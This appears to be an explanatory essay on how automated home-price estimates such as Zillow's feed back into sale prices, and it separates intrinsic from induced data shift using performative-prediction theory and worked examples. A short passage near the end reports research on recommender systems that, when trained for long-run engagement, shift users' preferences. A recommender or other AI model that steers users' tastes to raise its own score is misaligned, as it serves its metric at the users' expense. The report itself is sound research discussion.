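# Preference change and algorithmic feedback in market data: telling the two apart, and how feedback can cost a market its surplus

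## Two reasons why market data changes, and what a market can lose

An automated valuation model uses records of past sales to estimate what something would sell for. Websites publish such estimates for homes, rentals, loans and works of art, and the companies that produce them retrain their models as new sales come in. Buyers and sellers read the estimates before they trade, so the sales used to train the next model partly reflect the previous model's estimates.

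Zillow, a large US property website, publishes a free estimate of market value, called the Zestimate, for about 116 million homes. A neural network computes it from county and tax records, feeds from estate agents' listing services and facts that owners submit. Zillow updates it several times a week and shows a range around it, which is wider when the estimate is less certain. The company stresses that the Zestimate is not an appraisal and describes it as "designed to track the market, not drive it".

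Suppose a home would sell for $400,000 on average if nobody could look up an estimate for it. That average is the home's true value, v. Nobody observes v, because a home sells only once in many years; Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, define it through a thought experiment in which the same home sells thousands of times. The displayed estimate, z, is $410,000. The owner and the buyers have their own ideas about the price but also give some weight to the displayed estimate. From Zillow data, Malik and Manzoor put that weight, the reliance α, at about 15 percent on average, so a Zestimate $10,000 higher adds about $1,500 to the sale price. The home therefore sells for an expected $401,500, and this sale price, p, joins the records used to produce the next round of estimates.

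The sale then moves the estimates of other homes. Malik and Manzoor find that when one home sells for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rise by $2,000 or more. At that rate, the extra $1,500 adds about $300 to each of those 25 displayed estimates and, at the same reliance, about $45 to the price of any of them that sells, so the effect of a single mistake fades. In their model, the trouble comes from the weight people give to displayed estimates and the confidence the platform reports, which can push each other up over many rounds. The dollar figures support the model's assumptions, but Malik and Manzoor note that they do not confirm its mechanism or its findings.

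Zillow reports accuracy as a median error, meaning that half of sale prices fall within that distance of the Zestimate. Its tables of July 28, 2025 give 1.83 percent for homes on the market and 7.01 percent for all others. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, by the Illinois estate agent Firks (2026), quotes Zillow's newer figures, dated August 8, 2026, as 1.78 and 7.20 percent. The error is smaller for homes on the market because, as Firks points out, the model takes in the list price once an owner lists a home, and Zillow scores the last Zestimate it showed before the sale went pending. The smaller figure therefore partly reflects the seller's asking price, which the seller may have chosen after looking at an earlier Zestimate.

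Even the larger figure compares well with the errors people make without an algorithm. In studies that Malik and Manzoor collect from before the algorithms, people's own valuations were off by between 5.3 and 16 percent. The measures are not quite comparable, but it is reasonable for a seller to rely on a Zestimate.

### Kinds of change in the data

Suppose that a year later similar homes sell for $12,000 more. A new rail station accounts for $9,000 of the rise. The other $3,000 arose because displayed estimates in the area were too high and people relied on them. The $9,000 is intrinsic shift, the change in market data that would have occurred had nobody seen the model's output. The $3,000 is induced shift, the change that comes from people reacting to that output. The sales records contain only the total, so a company that retrains its model on them will treat all $12,000 as a change in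 what buyers want, even though $3,000 of it came from the company's own earlier estimates.

In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) make nearly the same distinction, using the terms "exogenous" and "endogenous". An ageing population is an exogenous cause of change, because it alters a hospital's data whether or not the hospital uses a predictive model. The change is endogenous if a model flags patients who are likely to return after discharge and the staff then give them extra care, because the model's use has changed the data.

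Shifts also differ in which part of the data changes. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For example, different homes come up for sale, but each kind still sells for the same price as before. In a concept shift, that relation changes, so buyers pay a different price for the same kind of home. Either type of shift can be intrinsic or induced, as these invented cases illustrate.

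| | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | A builder finishes a block of small flats, and flats make up more of the year's sales. | More people work from home, and buyers pay more for a spare room. |
| **Induced** | Owners with flattering displayed estimates put their homes up for sale, while others hold back. | Displayed estimates run high for homes with a pool, and buyers and sellers settle on higher prices for them. |

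### The claim about lost surplus

Malik and Manzoor write that housing data shifts partly because housing preferences evolve (intrinsic shift) and partly because of the model's own feedback (induced shift). If the feedback dominates, they write, "social surplus may be lost even as the ML algorithm reaches optimal accuracy".

This sentence comes from Malik and Manzoor's review of related literature, and the paper does not prove it. The paper's seven propositions concern the model's errors, people's reliance on its estimates and sellers' payoffs, and none adds up the gains of buyers and sellers. Malik and Manzoor work out the seller's choices in detail, treat buyers as a crowd, and argue informally that the results extend to buyers. They do prove the narrower result that, under certain conditions, sellers who dislike risk end up worse off than they would with no model.

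Malik and Manzoor write of a "covariate distribution shift", but in their model each home keeps its characteristics while the value buyers place on them drifts over time. In standard usage that is concept shift. The displayed estimate changes the price of a given home but not the stock of homes, so the shift it induces is also concept shift. An analyst can detect a covariate shift without looking at prices, by comparing this year's listings with last year's, but a concept shift shows up only in prices, which the displayed estimates have already influenced.

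"Optimal accuracy" is also ambiguous. It could mean a small gap between the platform's displayed estimate and the sale price, which the platform can compute, or a small gap between the estimate and the true value, which it cannot. For the home above, the first gap is $8,500 and the second is $10,000. The claim is most plausible if "accuracy" means closeness to sale prices, since people who follow an estimate bring the sale price closer to it, whether or not the estimate is correct.

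### What counts as a loss

Social surplus is the total gain from trade to buyers and sellers, net of the costs of searching, waiting and trading. Suppose a buyer values a home at $420,000 and the owner would sell it for anything above $380,000, her reserve. The buyer spends $3,000 on the search, and the seller spends $5,000 on keeping the home ready for visits. If they trade, the surplus is the $40,000 difference between their valuations minus $8,000 in costs, or $32,000, and the price affects only how they divide it.

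| What happens | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Social surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at a middling price | $400,000 | $17,000 | $15,000 | $32,000 |
| Sale at a price $10,000 higher | $410,000 | $7,000 | $25,000 | $32,000 |
| Sale after four extra months | $400,000 | $17,000 | $7,000 | $24,000 |
| Sale to a buyer who values the home at $405,000 | $400,000 | $2,000 | $15,000 | $17,000 |
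| No sale after the search | none | −$3,000 | −$5,000 | −$8,000 |

In the second row, an inflated estimate has cost the buyer $10,000. The seller has gained the same amount, so the market as a whole has lost nothing, though the buyer has good reason to complain.

The delay in the third row could arise if the seller sees a displayed estimate of $430,000, lists at that price, and pays $2,000 a month in upkeep and other costs until she accepts less. According to an older Zillow post, an underpriced home may sell for its low list price without the seller ever knowing she could have had more, whereas an overpriced home will not sell until the price comes down. Unlike underpricing, which mostly moves money from seller to buyer, overpricing also wastes time.

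For the misallocated home in the fourth row, suppose the keener buyer trusts a displayed estimate of $390,000 and offers no more than that, while a second buyer ignores the estimate and offers $400,000. The home goes to the buyer who wants it less, and the market loses $15,000 of surplus. This figure leaves out the losing bidder's search costs, which are the same either way. The sales record looks normal because $400,000 is an ordinary price for this home.

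The last row is the worst outcome because the seller holds out for $430,000, the buyer walks away, and both have spent money for nothing. An estimate that is too low can also prevent a sale, by keeping a home off the market. In Malik and Manzoor's model, an owner enters the market only if she expects to do better by selling than by keeping her home, so an owner who underestimates its price may never list it. Such losses are hard to find in market data because a home that does not sell has no sale price. A platform that computes its error rate from sales therefore leaves out the unsold home, even if the displayed estimate helped prevent the sale.

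Displayed estimates can also create surplus by reducing search costs. The average US buyer tours 15 homes and makes offers on 10, according to a survey that Malik and Manzoor cite. In the example, an estimate that halved the $8,000 of search costs would raise the surplus to $36,000. Whether a market loses on balance depends on which effect is larger and on how one treats risk, which a sum in dollars leaves out. If random errors push some prices up and others down, the gains and losses cancel between buyers and sellers, but a family with most of its savings in one house may strongly dislike the risk. Malik and Manzoor's proof that sellers lose depends on this dislike of risk, so it does not by itself establish a loss of surplus measured in dollars.

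### Performative prediction

Computer scientists have a general theory of models that change their own data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) starts from a distribution map, D(θ). θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data once a model with those parameters is in use. For housing, D(θ) would be the pattern of homes and sale prices in a market where everyone can see that model's estimates. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

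The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(x, p; θ)], with (x, p) drawn from D(θ).

In the housing case, x is a home's features, p is its sale price, and ℓ is a penalty for mispredicting the price, such as the squared error. The best model can then be defined in two ways, which can give different models. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of all models on the data it produced, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that model would produce.

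Perdomo and colleagues use biased coins to show that the stable and optimal forecasts can differ. In a numerical version of their example, a coin would land heads 70 percent of the time if nobody made a forecast, and every 10 points by which a forecast exceeds 50 percent raises the chance of heads by 2 points. A second coin, biased towards tails, mirrors the first. The stable forecast is 75 percent, since the coin then lands heads 75 percent of the time. The optimal forecast is about 83 percent. It is wrong, because the coin then lands heads only about 77 percent of the time, but the average squared loss falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

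*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a review of the field, distinguishes two routes to a low performative risk. A model can learn the existing pattern, or it can steer the data towards a pattern that is easier to predict. The optimal forecast in the coin example does some of each. The loss function does not measure whether anyone is better off with a more lopsided coin. For the same reason, a low performative risk in a housing market is not evidence of a high surplus.

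Stability is easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can check stability by retraining a model on the data it has produced and seeing whether the same model comes back. To certify that a model is optimal, the company would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that it would itself produce, but a company sees only the data from the model it has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model, even though a better one may exist.

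Housing has an extreme version of this. If every sale took place exactly at the displayed estimate, p would equal z whatever z was. Every model would then have zero loss and would therefore be both stable and optimal, even one that picked prices at random. Malik and Manzoor's market can end in this state of full reliance.

The basic theory leaves out half of the problem because it treats all shift as induced shift. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same data whenever it is deployed, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that data may change for many reasons, of which the framework treats only one. For a housing market in which tastes also change, the distribution map has to depend on the date as well as on θ.

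## How estimates and sale prices feed each other

In Malik and Manzoor's model, how far an old mistake carries forward depends on how much weight people give the displayed estimate and on whether similar homes share the mistake.

### How a home gets its price

At the start of each period, perhaps a month, an owner decides whether to put her home on the market and at what list price. Malik and Manzoor represent the buyers by one number, the most any buyer would pay that period, which varies randomly around an average. If this number reaches the list price, the home sells at that price. If not, the owner bears the cost of another period on the market and can change her price. The model has no bidding wars or haggling, although 10.7 percent of the homes in their data sold for more than 5 percent below the list price.

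A higher list price earns more if the home sells but makes a sale less likely. To set the best price, the owner would have to know the average best offer, but she has only a guess, which improves as she meets buyers. In the simplest version of the model, her guess is equally likely to be too low, right or too high, and she learns the true average after one period.

Suppose the best offer for a home each month is equally likely to fall anywhere between $392,000 and $416,000, and each month on the market costs the owner $6,000. An owner who knew this would do best to ask $404,000, which gives her an even chance of selling each month. An owner who doesn't know it starts by asking $12,000 more than her guess, since buyers may turn out keener than she thinks. If she guesses $380,000, she lists at $392,000 and sells at once. If she guesses $404,000 or $428,000, she lists at $416,000 or $440,000,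 finds no buyer, and sells only after coming down to $404,000. The average of the three sale prices is $400,000, the home's true value.

The guesses span $48,000 but the sale prices span only $12,000, because dealing with buyers corrects mistaken guesses. Malik and Manzoor put the variance of sale prices at one sixth of the variance of private valuations, though the numbers above give one twelfth.

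Once the platform displays an estimate, each person blends it with her own view:

valuation = (1 − α) × own estimate + α × z

People's own estimates are right on average, so the average sale price becomes (1 − α)v + αz. The reliance α depends on the accuracy the platform reports, but we hold it fixed for now.

Blending in a shared estimate makes people agree more, whether or not the estimate is right. Malik and Manzoor illustrate this with a painting worth $100. People's private guesses run from $80 to $120, and after they talk to one another, prices run from $96 to $104. If everyone gives half weight to an estimate of $110, valuations run from $95 to $115 and prices from $103 to $107. The prices are closer together but all too high, because discussion cannot correct an error that everyone took from the same estimate.

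### From sale prices to the next estimate

A home's true value moves as tastes change. The model treats this intrinsic shift as a random walk. Each round, the value changes by a random step that is as likely to be up as down, and nothing pulls it back to where it started.

In Malik and Manzoor's model, the platform trains on sale prices to match the price of each home in the data and to give similar homes similar estimates. This in effect sorts homes into groups, and each home's estimate is the average price at which homes in its group sold in the previous round. Zillow's system is far more elaborate, but an average comes close to its estimates. In three zip codes around Pittsburgh, the average price of the four or five comparable sales that Zillow listed for a home accounted for about 96 percent of the variation in Zestimates.

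The model splits the estimate's error into three parts:

v(t+1) − z(t+1) = [v(t+1) − v(t)] + [v(t) − v_K(t)] + [v_K(t) − p̄_K(t)]

Here v_K is the average true value of the homes in group K, and p̄_K is their average sale price. The first bracket is preference drift, the change in the home's value since the last round. The second is the effect of unpriced features, such as a view, that set the home apart from its group. The third is the finite-sample error, the gap between the group's average true value and its average sale price.

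Suppose a home was worth $400,000 last round, and the homes in its group were worth $395,000 on average. The group's sale prices averaged $397,000, which is the new estimate. The home's value has since risen to $404,000, so the estimate is $7,000 too low. Drift makes it $4,000 too low and unpriced features another $5,000, but $2,000 of this is offset because the group's homes sold for more than they were worth on average. The platform can leave fewer features unpriced by forming smaller groups, but each average then rests on fewer sales.

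Past estimates enter through the finite-sample error. Each sale price equals the home's true value, plus α times the error in the estimate that people saw, plus some noise from the particular buyer and seller. Averaging over the group gives

p̄_K(t) = v_K(t) + α × (average error of the displayed estimates) + (average noise)

As the number of sales grows, the average noise shrinks towards zero. The central question about this loop is whether the middle term shrinks too.

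### One group followed through time

Malik and Manzoor do not follow a single group from round to round, but their equations allow it. Suppose that all the homes in a group show the same estimate z(t), as the averaging rule implies, and that their values move together. From here on, v(t) is the group's average true value. The average sale price is (1 − α)v(t) + αz(t) plus noise, and it becomes the next estimate:

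z(t+1) = (1 − α)v(t) + αz(t) + noise

The new estimate is therefore a weighted average of the group's true value and the old estimate. The old estimate was itself partly based on the one before it, which still has weight α² in the new estimate, and so on for earlier estimates.

Suppose the estimate and the true value are both 100, and then the true value jumps to 110, perhaps because a good school opens. Without noise, sale prices would then move as follows.

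| Reliance α | Price in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rounds until the price is within 1 of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 108.5 | 109.8 | 110.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 107.5 | 108.75 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 101 | 101.9 | 102.7 | 22 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | never |

A round lasts as long as it takes new sales to replace the old ones in the averages, and Malik and Manzoor suggest a year. Zillow updates its estimates more often, but this does not shorten the round much if most of the sales behind the estimates stay the same. With yearly rounds and a reliance of 0.9, prices would take more than two decades to catch up with the school.

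True values do not jump once and then stand still, so there is always some catching up to do. Let e(t) be the estimate's error for the group, z(t) − v(t). Subtracting the new true value from both sides of the rule for z gives

e(t+1) = α × e(t) + noise − drift

The noise and the drift are new in each round and unrelated to the old error, so the variances add. If V is the level at which the error's variance settles, then V = α²V + drift variance + sampling-noise variance, and therefore

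V = (drift variance + sampling-noise variance) / (1 − α²)

Feedback multiplies the variance by 1.02 at a reliance of 0.15, by 1.33 at 0.5 and by 5.3 at 0.9. If drift and noise together have a standard deviation of $10,000 a round, the estimate's typical error at those levels is about $10,100, $11,500 and $22,900. At full reliance, the denominator is zero and the error grows without limit. These figures do not include the additional error from each home's unpriced features.

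The multiplier alone overstates the harm from reliance, because in Malik and Manzoor's model the sampling noise falls as reliance rises. People who rely on the same estimate disagree less, so a reliance of α multiplies the noise variance by (1 − α)². Suppose drift and noise each have a variance of 1 when nobody uses the estimate, giving an error variance of 2. At a reliance of 0.5, the error variance falls to 1.67 because each estimate draws on several rounds of sales. At 0.9, it rises to 5.3 because most of those sales are out of date.

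Some reliance therefore makes estimates more accurate where prices are noisy and tastes are stable. Housing is probably not such a market. In one of Malik and Manzoor's examples, people misjudge a $1 million home by $10,000. With errors of that size, the noise in an average of 25 sale prices is only about $800, while a 1 percent drift in the home's value is $10,000.

### Whether the errors average out

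These multipliers apply when similar homes share one estimate. Malik and Manzoor instead assume that the errors in the estimates are independent across the homes in a group. The average of n independent errors has only 1/n of the variance of one error, so high and low estimates largely cancel before the next round. The multiplier becomes 1/(1 − α²/n) and now applies to the whole error, including unpriced features.

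| Reliance α | Multiplier with one shared estimate | Multiplier with independent errors, 25 homes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.03 |
| 1 | no limit | 1.04 |

Malik and Manzoor treat the multiplier as exactly 1 from then on, which is reasonable if the errors are independent. Their rule for producing estimates makes independence unlikely. Suppose three homes in a group share an estimate of $410,000 but are worth $395,000, $400,000 and $405,000. The errors are $15,000, $10,000 and $5,000. Averaging cancels the differences between homes but leaves an error of $10,000, which is the gap between the shared estimate and the group's average value. Averaging over three hundred such homes would leave the same error.

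In practice, two neighbouring homes may have only some of their comparable sales in common, so their errors are partly shared. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the average of n errors is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single error. For 25 homes and a correlation of only 0.2, the average has 23 percent of the variance of a single error, compared with 4 percent if the errors were independent. A correlation of 0.2 would arise if the group's estimate was typically off by $10,000 and homes typically differed from their group's average by $20,000.

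In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) simulated 10,000 comparable homes, with price estimates based on the average of the previous week's list and sale prices. When they raised the estimates by 20 percent on average, list and sale prices jumped and took about 60 weeks to return to normal. Errors that averaged zero across homes did not significantly change average prices.

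The shared error faded because people passed on only part of it at each step. Fu and colleagues set the simulation so that a 1 percent rise in the estimate added 0.733 percent to the list price and 0.081 percent to the sale price, figures they had estimated from Zillow data. The simulation leaves out any direct effect of the list price on the sale price, although in their data a home listed 1 percent higher sold for about 0.94 percent more. Even if that whole difference were causal, a 1 percent rise in the estimate would raise the sale price by about 0.8 percent in total, and a single error would still die out. But the simulation holds true values fixed. Where values drift, new errors arrive as old ones fade, so estimates can be poor at any given time even though each error is eventually corrected.

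Economists have used a partial adjustment model to explain why human appraisers' valuations fluctuate less than sale prices. In this model, an appraiser moves only part of the way from past valuations to the new evidence, as the shared estimate does. *Heterogeneous Information and Appraisal Smoothing* shows that this explanation works only if all appraisers smooth in the same way. If they differ in what they know and how they interpret it, returns calculated from appraisals can vary either more or less than returns calculated from sales. A single algorithm applied to every home comes closer to uniform smoothing than separate appraisers do.

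Collecting more sales data does not correct a shared error. Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, proved a related result about users who take a displayed score at face value, as Malik and Manzoor's sellers do. Each user adds her private liking for an item to its score, picks the item with the highest total, and rates it. The platform averages the ratings to produce later scores. Suppose two hotels have qualities of 4.0 and 3.8, and each is worth an extra point to one guest in five. While the better hotel has the higher score, guests choose the other one only if they have a special liking for it, and they rate it 4.8 on average. The better hotel also gets the guests with no special liking for either, so its ratings average about 4.2. Schmit and Riquelme showed that, if the gap in quality is small enough, the platform keeps misleading a constant share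 of users however many ratings it collects.

Hotel ratings are distorted by who chooses which hotel, whereas sale prices are distorted because people move towards the estimate. Housing data could have both problems. In Malik and Manzoor's model the seller decides whether to list, but they solve it for the case in which every owner lists, and Fu and colleagues take the decision to list as given. Neither analysis therefore covers estimates that change which homes come up for sale.

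In their discussion of price bubbles, Malik and Manzoor come close to accepting that errors can be shared. They allow that a dozen inflated sales might leave homes of 1,500 to 2,000 square feet in one Austin neighbourhood overpriced for a long time, which could not happen if errors within a group were independent. They add that such errors cancel across the whole market, which is right if each group's values drift separately. But a fall in mortgage rates raises values in most groups at once and leaves most estimates too low. If all values rose steadily by 3 points a round, sale prices would trail them by 3 points at a reliance of 0.5 and by 27 points at 0.9, unless the platform corrected for the trend.

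### Whether prices become random

Malik and Manzoor conclude that, at full reliance, sale prices become "entirely random" and uncorrelated with true values. This does not follow from their formula for the error. At α = 1, the only terms left in the formula are the drift since the last round and the unpriced features, both of which are limited. The estimate would then be as good as if the platform had seen the group's true value one round earlier. The formula gives this result only because it lets the old errors cancel, and the result cannot be right either, because when everyone follows the estimate, sale prices provide no new information about what homes are worth.

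Their first proposition, that feedback always increases the true error, also rests on a sign error, a plus where the preceding line implies a minus. With the sign corrected, their simplified formula makes the true error fall as reliance rises. Restoring the small feedback term they dropped can make the true error rise again, but only slightly. In their example of $1 million homes, with 25 homes to a group and a reliance of 0.5, it rises by about $80 from $18,700.

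When a group of homes shares one estimate, full reliance on it stops prices from following values, but the prices stay constant instead of becoming random. Every home sells at exactly the displayed estimate, so the next estimate is the same as the last. If the estimate is $400,000, the homes keep selling for $400,000 even if changing tastes move their true value to $350,000 or $450,000. The gap between price and value can grow without limit as tastes keep changing.

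Prices would become random only if some noise, such as recording mistakes or a few rushed sales, remained when everyone followed the estimate. That noise would then pass in full into the next estimate, and nothing would pull the estimate back towards the true value. Either outcome requires a reliance of exactly 1. At 0.99, the error's variance is about 50 times that of the drift and noise, which is very bad but finite, and prices eventually follow values.

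*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning Systems* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes two similar extremes in a much more general setting, with house-price prediction as one example. It treats each round of training and use as a step that turns one distribution of data into the next, and it follows the residuals, the gaps between outcomes and predictions. Under the paper's conditions, the residuals can collapse to zero or spread out without limit. They can also settle into a fixed distribution, as they do in the one-group housing model whenever reliance is below 1.

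At full reliance in that model, the gap between the sale price and the estimate shrinks to zero, while the gap between the true value and the estimate widens without limit.

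## Defining the split between intrinsic and induced shift

Dividing a price change into intrinsic and induced shift requires imagining a second market that has the same homes, people and outside events as the real one, but where nobody ever sees a displayed estimate.

The true value v is by definition the average price in the imagined market. If p is the average price in the real one, then between dates 0 and 1

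intrinsic shift = v(1) − v(0)

induced shift = [p(1) − v(1)] − [p(0) − v(0)]

The induced shift is therefore the change in the gap between price and true value. If estimates have kept prices $5,000 too high for years, the gap has not changed, so there is no induced shift, even though every buyer overpays. The induced shift is negative when estimates keep prices from rising as much as true value. The intrinsic and induced shifts are both differences between prices, whereas *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the data as a weighted mix of outside and model-driven data.

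### Two histories behind one sale price

Suppose the true value (v), the displayed estimate (z) and the average sale price (p) of a group of homes all start at 100, and people give the estimate half the weight (α = 0.5). A year later the average price is 105. Under Malik and Manzoor's pricing rule, p = (1 − α)v + αz, at least two histories could have led to this price.

| History | True value | Displayed estimate | Price | Intrinsic shift | Induced shift |
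|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging estimate | 110 | 100 | 105 | +10 | −5 |
| Inflated estimate | 100 | 110 | 105 | 0 | +5 |

With the lagging estimate, buyers would have paid 110, but an estimate still at 100 kept them from paying that much. With the inflated estimate, tastes did not change. The sales records alone show a rise of 5 in both cases.

The company also knows what it displayed, so it can solve the pricing rule for the true value:

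v = (p − αz) / (1 − α)

This correctly gives (105 − 50)/0.5 = 110 for the lagging estimate and (105 − 55)/0.5 = 100 for the inflated one.

The formula needs the correct reliance. A company that used α = 0.3 by mistake would get 107.1 and 102.9. It would understate the change in tastes under the lagging estimate, and under the inflated estimate it would report a rise of 2.9 that never happened. The reason is clearer when the formula is rearranged:

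v = z + (p − z) / (1 − α)

To recover the true value, the company scales up the gap between the price and its own estimate. If it assumes too little reliance, it scales the gap up too little, and the value it recovers is too close to its estimate. A company that ignores reliance altogether sets α to zero and takes the price as the true value.

The estimate in the formula also has to be the one people saw when they agreed on a price. Suppose the lagging estimate was 100 when buyer and seller agreed, but the company had raised it to 106 by the time it recorded the sale. Using 106 would give a true value of 104 instead of 110. The price has to be an average over many sales, because any single price also reflects the particular buyer and seller. One value of α may not suit every home, since Malik and Manzoor find that reliance varies with the width of the range Zillow shows around its estimate.

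### Why recovery fails near full reliance

The more people rely on the estimate, the less the true value affects the price, and the more the formula magnifies that effect. The next table shows what happens when the company gets α wrong by 0.05 or records the average price 1 too high, with the true value fixed at 110 and the estimate at 100.

| Reliance α | Price | Recovered value, α 0.05 too low | Recovered value, α 0.05 too high | Error in value if the price is 1 too high |
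|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 108.5 | 109.4 | 110.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 109.1 | 111.1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 101 | 106.7 | 120 | 10 |

At 15 percent reliance, the average that Malik and Manzoor estimate, these mistakes hardly matter. At 90 percent, the same small error in α could lead the company to report a rise in value of either 7 or 20. At full reliance, the price equals the estimate and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. True values of 50 and 500 would then produce identical sales records, so collecting more sales data would not help.

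In Malik and Manzoor's model, reliance multiplies the noise from disagreement between buyers and sellers by 1 − α, so dividing by 1 − α only restores that noise to its original size. But the formula magnifies errors that reliance doesn't shrink, such as a misrecorded price or a discount missing from the public record.

### Choosing the baseline

The definition compares the real market with one that never had estimates, but other baselines are possible and lead to different results. Suppose the estimates were already too high at the start, with a true value of 100, an estimate of 110 and, at a reliance of 0.5, a price of 105. A year later, the true value is 104, the estimate is 116 and the price has risen by 5 to 110.

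| Baseline | Change without the model's influence | Change left over for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever saw an estimate | +4 | +1 |
| The website kept showing the old estimate of 110 | +2 | +3 |
| Tastes stayed as they were at the start | 0 | +5 |

The frozen estimate is the right baseline for a company deciding whether to publish an update. The company can create this baseline by leaving old estimates up for some homes. But prices in this baseline are still affected by the old estimate. True value rose by 4, but the price would have risen by only 2 because people would still have seen the old estimate of 110. To measure what buyers want, the baseline has to be a market without estimates.

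Researchers who study recommender systems, the programs that choose what users see in a feed, face the same choice. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first take users' initial preferences as the baseline. They call this baseline very crude, because people's preferences also change without a recommender, and a system built to minimise departures from the baseline would act to prevent any change in users' tastes.

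Their ideal baseline is how a user's tastes would develop if she could reach and take in all the content there is, without a recommender choosing what she sees. No such user exists, so they use a recommender that picks items at random. For house prices, random estimates would be a poor substitute for no estimates, because if people believed a random estimate, the price would still move towards it.

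### Which change to count first

Another choice arises when two things change at once and each alters the other's effect. Suppose a website launches its estimates during the year. Before the launch, homes are worth 100 and sell for 100. By the end of the year, a change in tastes has made them worth 110, the website shows 100, people give its estimate half the weight, and the price is 105. Together, the two changes raise the price by 5, but the share due to each depends on which is counted first.

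| Order of counting | Due to tastes | Due to the website |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes first | +10 | −5 |
| Website first | +5 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | +7.5 | −2.5 |

The launch alone would have had no effect, because an estimate of 100 was right for homes worth 100. The change in tastes alone would have added 10, but the two together add only 5. The shortfall of 5 is an interaction between the two causes, which an analyst can either report separately or assign to one of them.

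Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, address this problem for any number of causes. They replace the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and record how much each replacement changes the outcome. Each mechanism's effect can depend on the order of replacement, so they average it over all orders. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The shares add up to the total change, and a cause that makes no difference in any combination gets zero. The number of orders grows quickly, reaching 120 for five causes, but the average can be approximated.

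Averaging treats the causes equally, but its result, +7.5, is not the price change in any actual or hypothetical market. Intrinsic shift does describe such a change, because its definition has tastes change first, in a market without estimates. The display comes second, and the whole interaction is attributed to it. The intrinsic shift is therefore +10 regardless of how accurate the website's estimates are. The Shapley value is more useful where there is no natural order, for example when dividing an induced shift between two websites that launched in the same year.

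### When the model changes what people want

In the account so far, displayed estimates change what people pay but not what they would have paid without them. Malik and Manzoor assume this when they treat each person's own valuation as independent of the displayed estimate and right on average. The assumption is doubtful once a website has shown estimates for years, because buyers who keep seeing high estimates for homes with a pool may come to want a pool, or at least to see one as a good investment.

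People also learn from each other. A buyer who never looks at Zillow still hears what the house next door sold for, and the neighbours may have looked. *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows* (Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) gives this influence its own term in its equations, alongside people's response to the algorithm and a background source of change. A two-way split has to count it as either intrinsic or induced. Under the definition used so far, influence between neighbours is part of the induced shift only where it would not have occurred without the estimates.

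The recovery formula cannot make that distinction. Suppose homes would still be worth 100 if nobody had ever seen an estimate, but years of high estimates have raised people's own valuations to 106. The website shows 110, reliance is 0.5, and homes sell for 108. The formula returns 106, which is what homes would sell for if the website hid its estimates today, not the 100 they would sell for if it had never shown any. Compared with a starting price of 100, the induced shift is 8, of which 6 comes from changed valuations and 2 from the estimate now on display. A company using the formula would wrongly report the 6 as a change in tastes that it did not cause.

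Malik and Manzoor raise a related objection in a footnote. If an error leads everyone in the market to value a product more, one could say its true value has risen and no error remains. They answer that such contamination will not last indefinitely, so the gap is a short-run error. This answer is reasonable at low reliance but not near full reliance, where a shared error can last for decades.

The objection is harder to dismiss for recommenders, which may mainly affect users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences respond to what they see, and scored each recommender by the total engagement users got from the items they chose. A system trained to maximise long-run engagement scored 7.49 by the preferences users held at each moment. The same choices scored −0.08 by users' initial preferences and −1.09 by the preferences they would have developed under the random recommender.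 When the training also rewarded engagement under those two baselines, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, in the same order.

We cannot tell from data alone which of these scores measures how well the system served its users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define what an AI system should aim for when it can influence its users' preferences. Each either leads to undesirable influence or is too risk-averse. Carroll and colleagues also note that their own method assumes people have fixed preferences to begin with, which may be wrong. The definition of induced shift can still be applied to housing, where it covers any change in taste that would not have happened without the estimates. But it does not establish whether the change left buyers worse off, because someone who has learned to love her pool may not regard the price as a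 mistake.

### Three stages of induced shift

Induced shift also builds up over time. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, uses a simulated financial market to divide it into three stages. All investors see the same public records, and each has a private clue about what an asset will pay. A better algorithm extracts more from the public records. Shimao lets 55 percent of investors switch to a better algorithm and tracks how precisely the price reveals what investors have learned privately.

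At the first auction after the switch, the new algorithms have learned only from the old market. The immediate impact is a fall in precision from 2.47 to 2.26. Investors who can infer more from public records react less to their private information, so the price reflects less of it.

Next, the market keeps running with every algorithm's parameters frozen. The new prices enter the public record that the algorithms use, so their forecasts change without any retraining. Precision stays at 2.26 because it depends only on the frozen trading rules and on random supply. Other measures change, including how much an investor with a simple algorithm learns from the price, which rises from 0.36 units of information before the switch to 0.54 once the histories have adjusted.

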